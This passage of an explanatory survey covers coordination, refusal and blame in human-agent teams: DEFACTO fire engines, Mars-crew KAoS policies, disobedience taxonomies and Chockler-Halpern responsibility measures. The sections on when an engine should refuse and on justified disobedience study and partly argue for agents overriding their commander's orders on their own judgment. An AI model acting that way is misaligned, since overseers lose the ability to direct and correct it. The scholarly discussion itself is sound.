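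The experiments had only three volunteers, who fought the same fires 27 times, so practice may have affected the scores. The results show that a well-meaning commander can make a team of agents worse, which refutes the earlier claim that human involvement always helps, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. The agents were also simple by today's standards, and better agents would presumably need help less often.

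The researchers suggested testing a commander with four engines and using the result to choose a strategy for a larger team. Their own explanation of the drop counts against this, because if a person's orders can get worse when the team grows from four engines to six, a test with four will not reliably predict how good the orders will be with six.

### When should an engine refuse?

DEFACTO's agents dealt with bad orders by asking the commander for fewer orders. They could choose a strategy that limited the commander's role or, in extreme cases, left the commander out. Refusing an order that the commander has already given is different. For example, a fire engine might be spraying a house when its camera shows someone at an upstairs window, and the commander, looking at a map, orders it to a warehouse two streets away.

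The argument for refusing is that the engine has information the commander lacks. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) note in *RIAACT* that a person directing a team may have the overall picture even though it is impossible to give them a timely, accurate view of what each agent faces. The order then harms someone the commander never meant to harm, and the commander would probably not give it if they could see the window. Under Asimov's ranking, the engine should also refuse.

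The case against is that the engine may be mistaken or lack information. The shape at the window could be a coat on a stand. Or the person could be real, but a ladder crew is already on the stairs and there are forty people in the warehouse. There is a commander largely because an engine that sees only one street is badly placed to compare the needs of different streets.

There is a further objection when the engines work as a team. In the example above, four engines put out a fire in 6 minutes, but two never put it out. If the commander sends four and two refuse, the other two carry out their orders perfectly and achieve almost nothing. The engines that refused may have judged their own situation correctly, but the commander's plan depended on all four. Unless they report the refusal at once, nobody knows that the plan has failed.

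Schurr and colleagues concluded from the DEFACTO experiments that a team of agents "cannot blindly accept or blindly reject human input". *Asimovian Multiagents* specifies that agents must instead detect when they are uncertain and overcome that uncertainty while still keeping to Asimov's laws. The obvious way to overcome it is to check with the person who gave the order.

### Checking back

As in Electric Elves, whether it is worth asking depends on the price of the delay, but here the agent is doubting an order it already has. Let $p$ be the engine's estimate of the chance that the order is harmful, $L$ the loss from obeying a harmful order, $C$ the loss from refusing a good one, and $w$ the loss from waiting for an answer. Assume for now that the commander's answer will be right. The expected losses are

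$$\text{obey: } pL, \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{ask: } w.$$

With $L = 10$, $C = 5$ and $w = 1$, the engine should obey if $p$ is below 0.1, refuse if it is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the penalty for waiting, $w$, rises to 4, asking is never the best choice, and the engine should refuse if $p$ is above one third and obey otherwise. Asking is therefore best in most doubtful cases when there is time, but not when delay is dangerous, such as when the roof is about to collapse.

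Team size also affects $w$. If the commander needs 20 seconds to answer a question and ten engines ask at once, the last answer comes after more than three minutes. The commander's attention was already the scarce resource in DEFACTO, and requiring every agent to ask when in doubt uses more of it.

A question works better if the agent also shows what it can see. In a separate test, Schurr and colleagues asked 20 people who knew the university campus to use a flat map to allocate fire engines to two burning buildings, and then showed them the same scene in three dimensions. Ninety percent changed their allocation. The researchers did not report whether the new allocations were better, but the test suggests that many orders depend on what the commander sees on the screen.

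Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that checks back, and described it in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*. Before obeying, the robot runs through a list of questions. Does it know how to do this? Is it physically able to, and able to right now? Does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey? Would obeying break a norm, including by causing needless damage? The question about the speaker matters if strangers can give orders. Briggs and Scheutz imagine a prankster in a park who sends a care robot off for a pizza while the old woman it looks after is asleep on a bench. (Other roboticists have proposed a general duty to respond to people according to their roles.)

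The small humanoid stood near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and the robot ran through the list again and walked off the table into the person's arms. Checking back should let the commander supply facts that the robot lacks, as it did here. But the robot could not test the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz point out that a malicious person could have tricked it into a fall.

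Objections can also move people for the wrong reasons. In another experiment by the same researchers, people told a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. When the robot obeyed at once, every participant had it knock the tower down. When it protested, and eventually knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. The protests were not about harm to anyone. A commander could likewise give way to an engine that is insistent but mistaken, so a useful objection has to give a reason the commander can check.

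### Recording a justified refusal

Somebody also has to decide afterwards whether a refusal was acceptable. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, set out how a system of agents could do this. They define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, argue that agents should be capable of it, and distinguish four types:

- *Direct disobedience* is for the agent's own ends, such as a driverless taxi that speeds to save time.
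- A *norm exception* has a justification. For example, a robot guide dog refuses to step forward at a green light because a car is about to run the red.
- *Civil disobedience* is open and aims to change the norm, and the agent accepts the penalty.
- *Trolling* is violation for show, with no reason given.

The engine that stays at the house is claiming an exception. Under the proposal, the system first establishes that the norm of obeying the commander applied and that the engine broke it. It then waives or reduces the sanction if the engine has offered a justification that passes validation and the enforcement policy allows a waiver in such a case. To pass, the justification must be relevant to the violation, fit the recorded account of events, and not conflict with reliable evidence.

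The violation stays on record even when there is no penalty, which is an advantage over writing an exception into the rule. If engines keep refusing the same kind of order, the records will show it, and someone can find out whether the orders or the engines' cameras are at fault.

Validation is the weak point, because if the engine's own camera is the only evidence from the scene, nothing can contradict it, and a justification based on a faulty camera may pass. If firefighters later find the coat stand, the justification fails, and by default the system treats the engine like the taxi that sped to save time. The engine can avoid this if the system accepts its faulty camera as an excuse and treats the violation as unintentional. A designer who wants agents to refuse in doubtful cases should probably make this excuse easy to use, because otherwise penalties for honest mistakes will teach agents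 to obey.

Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent could decide whether to disobey. For each pair of options, it adds up the reasons in favour of one and, separately, the reasons that count against the other. Option $a$ is acceptable against $b$ if

$$JW(a \parallel b) \ge RW(b \parallel a),$$

where $JW$ (justifying weight) is the support for choosing the first option over the second and $RW$ (requiring weight) is the force of the reasons against choosing the second. If $RW(a \parallel b) > JW(b \parallel a)$, the agent must not choose $b$ when $a$ is available. Keeping the two sums apart lets an agent conclude that refusal is permissible without being required. The weights are set by hand, though, and small changes matter. In the main example, an activist considers posting banned health images in open protest, and the reasons against obeying the ban outweigh the support for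 obeying by 5 to 4. Add one point of support, and obeying becomes acceptable too.

The proposal has not been tested in experiments. It assumes a single system of norms, so it is not sufficient for an agent under two authorities. It also assumes that the institution applying the norms makes no mistakes.

### Two authorities, two instructions

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs what followed. The controller in Zurich, working alone while a colleague rested, noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. The collision-avoidance devices on board then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's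 crew followed its device, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the Boeing's device first told it to descend, and all 71 people on board died. The Boeing's crew had reported its descent to Zurich only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU found that the international and national rules on the devices were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization's procedures now require pilots to follow the device even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The devices on two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, which protects them only if both crews give the device priority.

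## A Mars crew with a shared duty to keep everyone safe

Unlike DEFACTO's fire engines, a crew on Mars would not have a commander who could answer within seconds. According to Smets, van Diggelen and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing Human-Agent Teams for Future Space Missions*, a radio message can take up to 22 minutes each way, so in an emergency the crew has to decide for itself who does what.

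In 2009, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues at Utrecht University and the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition wrote rules for a shared duty to keep everyone safe and tried them on a simulated Mars crew. Their prototype, described in *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, has five astronauts and two rovers, all simple Java programs. Two of the astronauts, Benny and Brenda, are collecting rocks when Benny's spacesuit fails. Brenda and a software assistant predict that he will get hypothermia. A rover has to carry him to the habitat, where one colleague operates on him and another nurses him.

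### Why "ensure safety" cannot be a duty of each member

Suppose every member had its own duty to ensure Benny's safety. Rover 1 can carry him but cannot operate on him, and Albert can operate only after someone has brought Benny in. No member has a single action that ensures his safety, so each would be in breach however well it did its part. If members could fulfil the duty by enlisting others, several of them might make conflicting rescue plans that need the same two rovers.

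A designer could write narrower duties in advance, so that Rover 1 fetches the casualty, Albert operates and Herman nurses, but these would suit this accident and not every emergency. A fire in the habitat needs a different plan, and if Albert is the casualty, he can't carry out his duty to operate.

For these reasons, van Diggelen and colleagues made the duty a collective obligation of the whole team. Their rules turn this obligation into tasks for individuals after the accident, when the crew knows what has happened and who is available.

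### The rules in order

The rules run on KAoS, a system for writing policies (its term for norms) and applying them to software agents and robots. A KAoS policy permits an action, forbids it, requires it or waives a requirement. For example, a policy can require robots to beep before they move. Designers compose policies from menus in near-ordinary English. KAoS then sends the policies to a guard on each machine, which the agent consults before acting. If two policies conflict, the one with the higher priority applies. Because the policies are separate from the agents' own programs, even very simple rovers can take part, as can agents from other developers.

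For the Mars crew, the policies work as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The duty to ensure safety begins when a member observes a safety-critical event, such as a spacesuit failure.
2. **Notice.** If the team has a leader, the observer must notify the leader. If it has none and the observer cannot fulfil the duty, the observer must notify the whole team. Members who learned of the event from a teammate need not pass it on.
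3. **Leadership.** A leader must treat the team's duty as its own. If there is no leader, a member that knows it can fulfil the duty must take the role.
4. **Planning.** The leader may make a plan.
5. **Requests.** The leader may ask members to carry out the steps.
6. **Reports.** A member that finishes a requested task must notify whoever requested it. If it knows who acts next, it notifies that member instead.

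No member can perform the whole rescue alone, so "can fulfil the duty" has to mean something like "can organise others to fulfil it". KAoS supports this with a directory where members register their capabilities and a leader can look up who is able to operate.

Two further policies are optional. One bans requests to the team as a whole, so the leader has to name someone for each task. The other bans the leader from letting members coordinate the order of the steps themselves. The designer can switch each policy on or off, and can appoint a leader in advance or wait for a volunteer, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ kinds of team.

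### How a plan comes to count as ensuring safety

The leader now has an individual duty to perform "ensure safety", which is still not something anyone can do directly. The plan fills the gap. By making one, the leader adds a rule of the form

$$X \text{ counts as } Y \text{ in context } C.$$

In the Mars example, $X$ is bringing Benny to the habitat and then nursing him, $Y$ is ensuring safety, and $C$ is the failure of Benny's suit at 11:00. Once the steps in $X$ have the status "performed", KAoS infers that $Y$ has been performed too. An agent complies with a duty if the required action has that status before the deadline, whoever did the work, so the leader can comply even if others bring Benny back and nurse him.

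The rule applies only in its context, so the same trip to the habitat would not count as ensuring safety if the habitat were on fire. Whoever makes the plan still has considerable power, because the plan changes what the team has to do to fulfil its duty. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore treat planning as a right of the leader rather than of every member.

Their definition has a serious weakness. KAoS treats the duty to ensure safety as fulfilled once the team completes the steps, whatever Benny's condition. If he dies after Albert has operated and Anne has nursed him, the duty still counts as fulfilled. The same is true if the leader leaves a necessary step out of the plan. The example plan above omits the surgery that the simulated crew later performs. A designer could add a condition on the result, such as a stable body temperature, but a team member would then have to measure it.

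### The same accident with two kinds of team

Van Diggelen and colleagues published a step-by-step trace for each of the two most different teams. In the more centralised team, Herman leads from the start. Brenda notifies him, then he makes a plan and asks Rover 1 to fetch Benny. When Rover 1 reports back, Herman asks Albert to operate. When Albert reports back, Herman asks Anne to nurse.

In the other team, nobody leads at first. Brenda notifies all six of her teammates, including Benny. Anne takes the role of leader, makes a plan and sends three requests to the whole team: bring Benny to the habitat, then operate on him, then nurse him. Rover 1, Albert and Herman each take on one.

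The table gives the number of messages and policy decisions in each trace. KAoS makes a policy decision each time it determines that an agent is required, allowed or forbidden to do something.

| | Herman leads from the start | Anne volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages raising the alarm | 1 | 6 |
| Requests | 3 | 3 |
| Messages after a finished task | 3 | 2 |
| **All messages** | **7** | **11** |
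| Decisions that an agent must lead | 0 | 4 |
| Other policy decisions | 8 | 7 |
| **All policy decisions** | **8** | **11** |

The extra messages all come from the alarm, because Brenda has no leader to call. The count also understates the difference, since it treats a message to the whole team as one message. If each other member must be sent a separate message, a team of $n$ members carrying out a plan of $k$ steps needs $2k(n-1)$ messages with a volunteer and $2k+1$ with Herman. For a three-step plan, the volunteer's team needs 36 messages with seven members and 114 with twenty, while Herman's team needs 7 in both cases.

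But Herman sends or receives every message in his team, so if he drops out after the first request, the rescue stops. Anne could drop out after sending her three requests, and the others would still know what to do and in what order. The researchers add that a fixed leader lets the designer choose the best agent for the most important job and makes it easier to find out who was responsible for a failure. But the leader may be far from the accident, and it takes time for reports to go up the hierarchy and for orders to come back down.

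The volunteer's trace includes four decisions that an agent must take the leader's role, one each for Anne, Rover 1, Albert and Herman. This happens because a request to the whole team becomes a new collective obligation, which needs its own leader. The researchers don't explain how this fits with their rule that a team can have only one leader at a time. Perhaps Anne gives up the role once she has sent her requests, or each task has a separate leader.

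The second oddity is that Anne is never told the rescue is complete, although the rule on reports seems to require it. She hears when Benny has reached the habitat and when the operation is over, but the trace ends when Herman nurses Benny.

The traces provide little evidence about safety. The rescue was a screen animation in which every step succeeded, and the researchers measured neither how long it took nor how often a crew would save the casualty, though later experiments with language models have measured what a leader adds to a team. The traces do show that a small set of general policies can turn one shared duty into specific tasks, and that changing a few settings changes who gets them.

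### Preventing two leaders

Anne and Albert might both receive Brenda's alarm and know that they can organise a rescue. To become leader, an agent has to register with the directory, which accepts a registration only if no other leader is available. If Anne's registration arrives first, the directory accepts it and refuses Albert's, so he remains an ordinary member. The three identical robots in the hall got stuck because they had no such directory and had to rely on each other's movements alone.

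The method works only if everyone can reach the directory. The KAoS architecture that Smets and colleagues describe can have more than one directory service, and these are only partially synchronised. If a radio failure cut two of them off from each other, each could presumably accept a different leader.

The first agent to volunteer may also not be the best leader. The policy applies to an agent that "knows" it can fulfil the duty, but a program can act only on the information it has, which may be wrong. Suppose Rover 2 has an old map that shows a clear route to Benny, and it registers as leader a moment before Anne tries to. The directory rejects Anne's registration, and since the team now has a leader, the policies no longer require her to volunteer. No policy removes Rover 2 or makes it step down when it reaches a blocked road. A mistaken volunteer can therefore be worse than none, because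 it keeps out somebody who could have helped.

People sometimes sort out roles without a register, but current AI agents may be worse at it. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game where players adjust their guesses and receive feedback only on the group's combined result. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. More people did this in larger groups, but none of the language-model agents did it. The game did not involve an emergency, but the result is a reason to give such agents an explicit rule about who acts.

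### When a step fails

Suppose Rover 1 breaks an axle on its way to Benny. The policies require it to report when it finishes, but it never finishes, so Herman waits for the report and Albert waits for Herman. In the volunteer's team, Rover 1 has taken on the job of fetching Benny, so Rover 2 has no reason to step in. Once the deadline passes, KAoS can establish that someone has not complied, but no policy specifies what the team should do about it.

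Van Diggelen and colleagues left this to future work. They suggested that leaders should monitor their plans and make new ones when necessary, and that members should report failures. Some of them had already written policies for reporting failures for a field exercise in which two people and seven robots surveyed a port and then hunted for an intruder. *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination* (Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2008) lists these policies. When a robot completed, aborted or failed at a task, it had to notify whoever had requested the task. When a joint task ended, it had to notify the other participants. The researchers also had a first version of a program for choosing backup plans. They also wanted robots to report when they were struggling or running late. With such a report, Herman would have learned about the axle sooner.

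*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes, for language-model agents, treating each request as a commitment with duties on both sides. The requester, whether a person or an agent, has a continuing duty to monitor the work from the start, check evidence of the result against an agreed criterion, and look for a replacement if the helper fails. Once the helper agrees to the request, it has to do the work and report important changes. A helper that passes on part of the work keeps its own commitment and must also monitor the next helper.

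Under these rules, Herman would have to notice the missing rover and consider sending the other one. He would also need evidence that Benny had reached the habitat. This requirement partly fixes the weakness in "counts as", but only if somebody chose the right criterion.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with ten others on office-style tasks that involved several software services and deliberately introduced failures. They divided the tools at random among the agents so that none could complete a task alone, as with the rover and the surgeon. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents using the ten other methods reported between 74% and 96% of failures, but when they changed course after a failure, the change solved or avoided the problem in only 13% to 64% of cases. Agents using the new method reported 100% of failures, and their changes of course solved or avoided the problem in 67% of cases.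 A duty to report failures, as in the port exercise, is therefore useful but doesn't ensure that agents resolve them.

Both halves of the commitment improved the score. The full method scored 72.8 on the tasks, compared with 60.4 without the requester's explicit duties and 50.4 without the helper's. The team also did better when all agents initially received the task than when only the most relevant agent did (61.5). This favours Brenda's alarm to the whole team over a call to one person, at least when messages take few resources to send. Even the full method reached an average completion score of only 65.4%, which would be poor for a rescue service.

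Robots also have to keep a shared record up to date while they move around. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) propose a shared ledger in which robots record what each has committed to, how far it has got, what has failed and who has taken over. Each robot would remain responsible for its own sensing, movement and immediate safety. Rover 2 could learn from the ledger that Rover 1 had stopped and take over the trip. The researchers have not tested the ledger, and their experiment covered only whether a newly added robot benefits from the team's merged memory of a place.

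### Policies that a passenger can override

Everything so far assumes that the agents obey. In the prototype they do, because their programs check with the guard and carry out whatever it requires, but KAoS itself does not force them to. *Modelling MECA scenarios using Brahms and KAoS* (de Rijk, Senster and ten Thije, 2009) describes a second simulation of Benny's accident, in which three students at Delft University of Technology explored what can happen as a result.

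Here Benny and Brenda are already riding to the habitat when the rover's software assistant learns of a crater on the route. One policy requires the rover to stop when it receives information about a possible hazard, and another forbids it from driving through a crater deeper than a set limit. The assistant then asks the passengers whether to obey the second policy and take a detour, because they may understand the situation better than it does. If Brenda refuses the detour, the rover drives into the crater and crashes.

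Brenda has to stop to answer the question while she is moving the unconscious Benny into the recovery position, following instructions one step at a time. If no passenger replies, the assistant passes the question to the habitat. This is a sensible precaution, and the Mars rules could use something similar when a leader doesn't respond. It always works in the simulation, but only because the students programmed Herman to answer every time.

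Smets and colleagues also scripted the crash, so it shows that a person can override a safety policy with disastrous results, but not how often real astronauts would do so. In 2010, they were still planning to test the scenario with human participants.

### A team in which nobody volunteers

The rules can also fail when no rover is broken and no passenger disobeys. Suppose there is no leader, and Brenda, who cannot organise a rescue, notifies everyone. Each of the others concludes that it cannot organise one either. Normally each would have to notify the team, but under the policies they don't have to because Brenda already has, so nobody is required to do anything more.

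Some of the others may be wrong about what they can do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in teams of software agents into 20 types. In one, an agent concludes that it lacks a capability because one way of using a tool is unavailable to it. In another, a lead agent never contacts a colleague who has what the task needs, even though a directory lists that colleague. So even if the directory lists Anne as a capable nurse and Albert as a surgeon, Anne still has to recognise that she can lead, and whoever leads has to look for Albert.

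Van Diggelen and colleagues mention a fixed line of succession as a possible remedy but did not include it in their prototype. The next person in line would become leader whether or not they felt able to help, and would at least have to try to find someone who could. Without such a rule, every member can comply with all of its individual policies while nobody helps Benny after his fall, and the policies do not determine which member, if any, is to blame.

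## Who is to blame when a group fails its duty

The Mars policies leave open who is to blame when nobody volunteers. In a smaller example, three identical robots and a human supervisor work in a warehouse where site rules require the team to keep the fire exit clear. At nine o'clock a steel beam slides off a rack and blocks the exit. Moving it takes at least two robots, and any two can do it. The supervisor could order two of them to move it, but she is on the phone. At a quarter past nine an inspector finds the beam still blocking the exit.

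The exit is still blocked, but the maker of each robot can correctly say that its robot could not have moved the beam alone, and the supervisor can correctly say that the robots didn't need an order.

### Who must act and who must answer

Under a group rule such as "the team must keep the exit clear", different agents can have different roles. *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* (Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos, 2014) distinguishes the *addressees*, to whom the norm applies, from the *actors*, who have to do something, and the *responsibles*, who must see that the norm is upheld and can face a sanction if it isn't. When a norm concerns one agent, that agent is usually all three.

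The main example is school attendance. The law addresses children under 16, who must go to school themselves, but their parents are to blame if they don't. In a contract to empty a house that contains a piano, the removal company is the addressee and answers for the result, but a subcontractor moves the piano because that takes special equipment.

Those who must carry out a group's duty can be each member separately, a representative, or the group acting together. Those who answer for a failure can be any of the same three, which gives nine types of norm. In one type, a secretary takes the minutes of a meeting, but the chairman answers for them. In another, the child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the whole class misses morning break.

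For the beam, it matters whether the members act separately or together. Members of a conference committee can write their reviews any time before the deadline, but people lifting a table have to lift at the same time. If robot 1 waits alone at the beam from 9:03 to 9:05, and robot 2 arrives at 9:08, finds nobody and leaves, both have turned up but the exit is still blocked.

Aldewereld and colleagues define groups as sets, which can have a required size. In their terms, the designer could write the fire-exit rule like this, with $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the robots and $s$ for the supervisor:

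- Addressees: $\{r_1, r_2, r_3, s\}$
- Actors: any $A \subseteq \{r_1, r_2, r_3\}$ with $|A| = 2$
- Responsibles: $\{s\}$

Under this version, the supervisor is to blame for the blocked exit because she had to make sure that two robots moved the beam. If the designer had listed the three robots as responsibles, they would face the sanction instead of her. Blame therefore depends partly on a choice the designer made before the beam fell. Legal liability is a separate matter. Neither version specifies which two robots should have gone.

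### What a plan adds

A plan can specify who must do what by dividing the work into tasks and assigning each one to somebody. Suppose the warehouse's plan for obstructions has robots 1 and 2 lift the object, robot 3 keep people away, and the supervisor check the exit afterwards. If robot 2 waits at the beam while robot 1 stays at its charger, robot 1 is to blame.

Even then, "robot 1 is responsible" can mean at least four things:

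- Robot 1 *had the task*, because the plan gave it the job of lifting.
- Robot 1 *caused the failure*, because the beam would have moved if it had come.
- Robot 1 is *blameworthy*, because it also knew that staying away would break the rule. If nobody sent it the plan, it caused the failure without being blameworthy.
- Robot 1 is *accountable*, because the original plan appointed it. Suppose it had the authority to pass the job to robot 3 and did so, and robot 3 never came. Robot 3 then caused the failure, but robot 1 still has to account for it.

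Each member also has to know that the others know the plan. *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions* (Tamminga and Duijf, 2019) studies how a group's public adoption of a plan changes the situation in which each member decides. A robot has little reason to go to the beam if it might wait there alone. If the plan pairs robots 1 and 2, and each can count on the other having accepted it, both have a reason to go.

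Without a plan, no robot has the task of lifting. Tamminga and Hindriks (2020) argue that each member still has a duty to help ensure that the group fulfils its obligation. For a robot in the warehouse, this could mean going to the beam, calling another robot or interrupting the supervisor's phone call. A robot that did none of these has failed in its own duty, even though its maker is right that it couldn't have moved the beam alone. This seems the best answer to the maker's defence, although "help ensure" doesn't specify how much help is enough.

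### How much each robot's choice mattered

The simplest test of whether something caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without it. If robot 1 had gone to the beam and the other two had stayed away, the exit would have remained blocked. The same is true of robots 2 and 3, so by this test no robot's inaction caused the failure.

Chockler and Halpern (2018; first published in 2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by also running the test in circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. Let $k$ be the fewest other changes needed before this member's choice would have made the difference. The member's *degree of responsibility* is then

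$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or zero if its choice was not a cause at all. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other votes have to change before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive, and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

In the warehouse, if robot 2 had gone to the beam, robot 1's choice would have decided whether the beam moved. That is only one change, so $k = 1$ and robot 1's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as it is for the other two robots. The three degrees can add up to 3/2 because they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

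With thirty robots in the warehouse instead of three, each still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because only one other robot would have to come to make its choice decisive. In general, if nobody comes and the beam needs $m$ robots, each has a degree of $1/m$, however many robots are in the warehouse. Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders feel less responsible when there are more of them, but by this measure a larger team doesn't make any member less responsible.

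Now suppose that robot 2 did go and pushed, but could not clear the exit alone. Robots 1 and 3 could each have cleared it by joining robot 2, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, double what it was when robot 2 stayed away. Robot 2 has a degree of 0.

The supervisor's degree is 1 if the robots would have obeyed her, because one order would have been enough, and 0 if they were programmed to ignore her. To calculate the degree, an investigator therefore needs a model of how everyone would have responded, and people can disagree about that model too.

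### What each robot believed

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what the robots knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

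Suppose robot 1 thought there was an 80% chance that the other two would move the beam without it, and a 20% chance that neither would go. If the others cleared the exit, robot 1 would have no responsibility for a blocked exit, and if neither went, it would have a degree of 1/2. Its degree of blame for staying away is

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.1 .$$

If all three robots had the same belief about the others, each has a degree of blame of only 0.1, even though all three were badly wrong. Under this calculation, bystanders largely escape blame if they believe that somebody else must be dealing with the problem.

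Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what the agent should have known. If the robots shared a task list showing that nobody had taken the job, robot 1 should have expected neither of the others to go, and its degree of blame rises to 1/2. So besides helping the robots coordinate, a shared record makes it harder to excuse a robot that stays away.

Neither number measures moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, so the supervisor's degree would be the same if she had been calling an ambulance.

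### Different numbers for the same failure

If the site fines a team of three robots, the obvious way to split the fine is to charge each robot's owner a third. This treats blame as a single unit, so each share shrinks as the team grows, to 1/30 in a warehouse with thirty robots.

Yazdanpanah and Dastani propose a measure for groups, in a paper collected by Noriega and Sensoy (2015), in *COIN@AAMAS2015 Pre-Proceedings*. It looks forward, to what a group could do to prevent an outcome, and not back at what the group did. Take every group $M$ that can prevent the outcome whatever everyone else does and that has no member to spare. The score of a group $C$ is the largest share of any such $M$ that it can supply:

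$$\max_M \frac{|C \cap M|}{|M|} .$$

In the beam example, the groups with no member to spare are the three pairs of robots. A single robot therefore scores 1/2, while any pair or all three together score 1. The supervisor scores 0 if the robots are free to disobey her, because she can't guarantee that the beam moves. Her degree of responsibility was 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula because the robots would have obeyed her.

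Both formulas give a robot 1/2 here, but only by coincidence. Yazdanpanah and Dastani give the example of an operation in which the patient dies if the anaesthetist refuses to take part, or if both the surgeon and the surgeon's assistant refuse. Two groups can keep the patient alive with no unneeded members: the anaesthetist with the surgeon, and the anaesthetist with the assistant. The group measure gives each of the three people 1/2. It also gives the surgeon and assistant together 1/2, because adding the assistant to the surgeon doesn't supply the missing anaesthetist. If only the anaesthetist then refuses and the patient dies, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the anaesthetist 1 and the other two 0. The group measure stays the same because it depends only on what people could have done beforehand.

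Another measure applies to groups that can't yet prevent the outcome but may later be able to. It equals $1/(\ell + 1)$, where $\ell$ is the fewest steps before the group gains that power. If the supervisor could take direct control of two robots after one step of authorisation, she would score 1/2.

The numbers for the blocked exit answer different questions:

| Measure | One robot | All three robots | Question |
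|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/3 | 1 | How should the team split one fixed penalty? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 3/2 (added up) | How close did the robot's choice come to deciding the outcome? |
| Degree of blame, with an 80% belief that the others would act | 0.1 | 0.3 (added up) | How much responsibility should the robot have expected to bear? |
| Yazdanpanah and Dastani's group measure | 1/2 | 1 (as a group) | How much of a team able to clear the exit could the robot supply? |

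A site manager who used degrees of responsibility to divide a repair bill among three owners would charge each of them half, and so collect 150% of the cost. Equal division doesn't help an investigator find out what went wrong, because it gives robot 2 a third of the blame whether or not it went to the beam.

### Punishing the whole team

The people imposing a penalty can also divide it more finely when they can see more of what happened. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, distinguishes three situations. Suppose three robots face a penalty of 300 points because a beam is blocking an exit. If the inspector sees only the beam, the fair division is 100 points each, because the inspector has no grounds for treating the robots differently. If the inspector can see from a log that robot 2 did what the plan required and the others didn't, robots 1 and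 3 can lose 150 each. With a full record of everybody's actions, the inspector can weight each robot's share by what it did. For example, if two robots were carrying the beam away and one suddenly went in the opposite direction, that robot could lose all 300.

Blame is hardest to divide when the work is joint. If robots 1 and 2 both gripped the beam and it didn't rise, a log of who was present won't show which of them failed to lift.

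An inspector who can't tell the members apart may have to penalise all of them, but some people would do so even if the inspector could. The argument for this is that a shared penalty gives members a reason to watch each other. Robot 2 can see that robot 1 is idling at its charger, while the supervisor on the phone can't. If calling robot 1 uses up five points' worth of robot 2's working time, and robot 2 would lose 100 points over a blocked exit, then even a call with only a one-in-ten chance of success is worth making, because it saves ten points on average.

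This incentive weakens as the team grows. If thirty robots share the 300 points, each stands to lose only ten, so a robot that makes the same call saves one point on average but gives up five. The teacher's threat that the whole class will miss morning break doesn't weaken as the class grows, because each child still loses the entire break.

A group penalty is open to the objection that it also falls on members who did everything they could. If robot 2 went to the beam, called the others and pushed until a quarter past nine, it still loses 100 points. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be justified. In Dybalova's summary, Tännsjö says we can hold a whole group morally responsible and punish it, including its innocent members. Braham and van Hees argue that an agent is responsible for a harm only if it had a reasonable option to act otherwise, and robot 2 had already taken the best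 option available. Robot 2's owner may have to pay for the penalty, so the unfairness can matter even if nobody minds a robot being treated unfairly.

Fairness aside, group penalties can also give each robot a reason not to help. Suppose a robot loses ten points by going to the beam, and every robot loses 100 if the exit stays blocked. A robot that expects the others to stay away loses 100 by staying away and 110 by going, so it stays away. If all three expect this, nobody goes, and no robot can do better by changing its mind alone. If instead only the robots that stayed away lose the 100 points, a robot that expects to be alone loses 100 by staying away and ten by going, so it goes, and so do the others.

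A penalty for absence therefore gets the robots to the beam, provided that somebody can check who came. But once robot 2 is there, it loses nothing more if the exit stays blocked, so it has no reason to call anyone. The designer could fix this by making the call part of each robot's own duty, in line with Tamminga and Hindriks's view of what members owe the group. (Later experiments have tested penalties on individual language-model agents.)

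In Dybalova's scheme, one agent, which may be a person, decides how to divide the group's task into individual norms and how to divide the sanction. This makes it clear in advance who will be penalized for what. It also gives that agent power over the others, so she adds higher-level norms to limit that power. The scheme doesn't work well when agents can leave the team freely, because they can leave to avoid their penalties.

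### When a team counts as an agent

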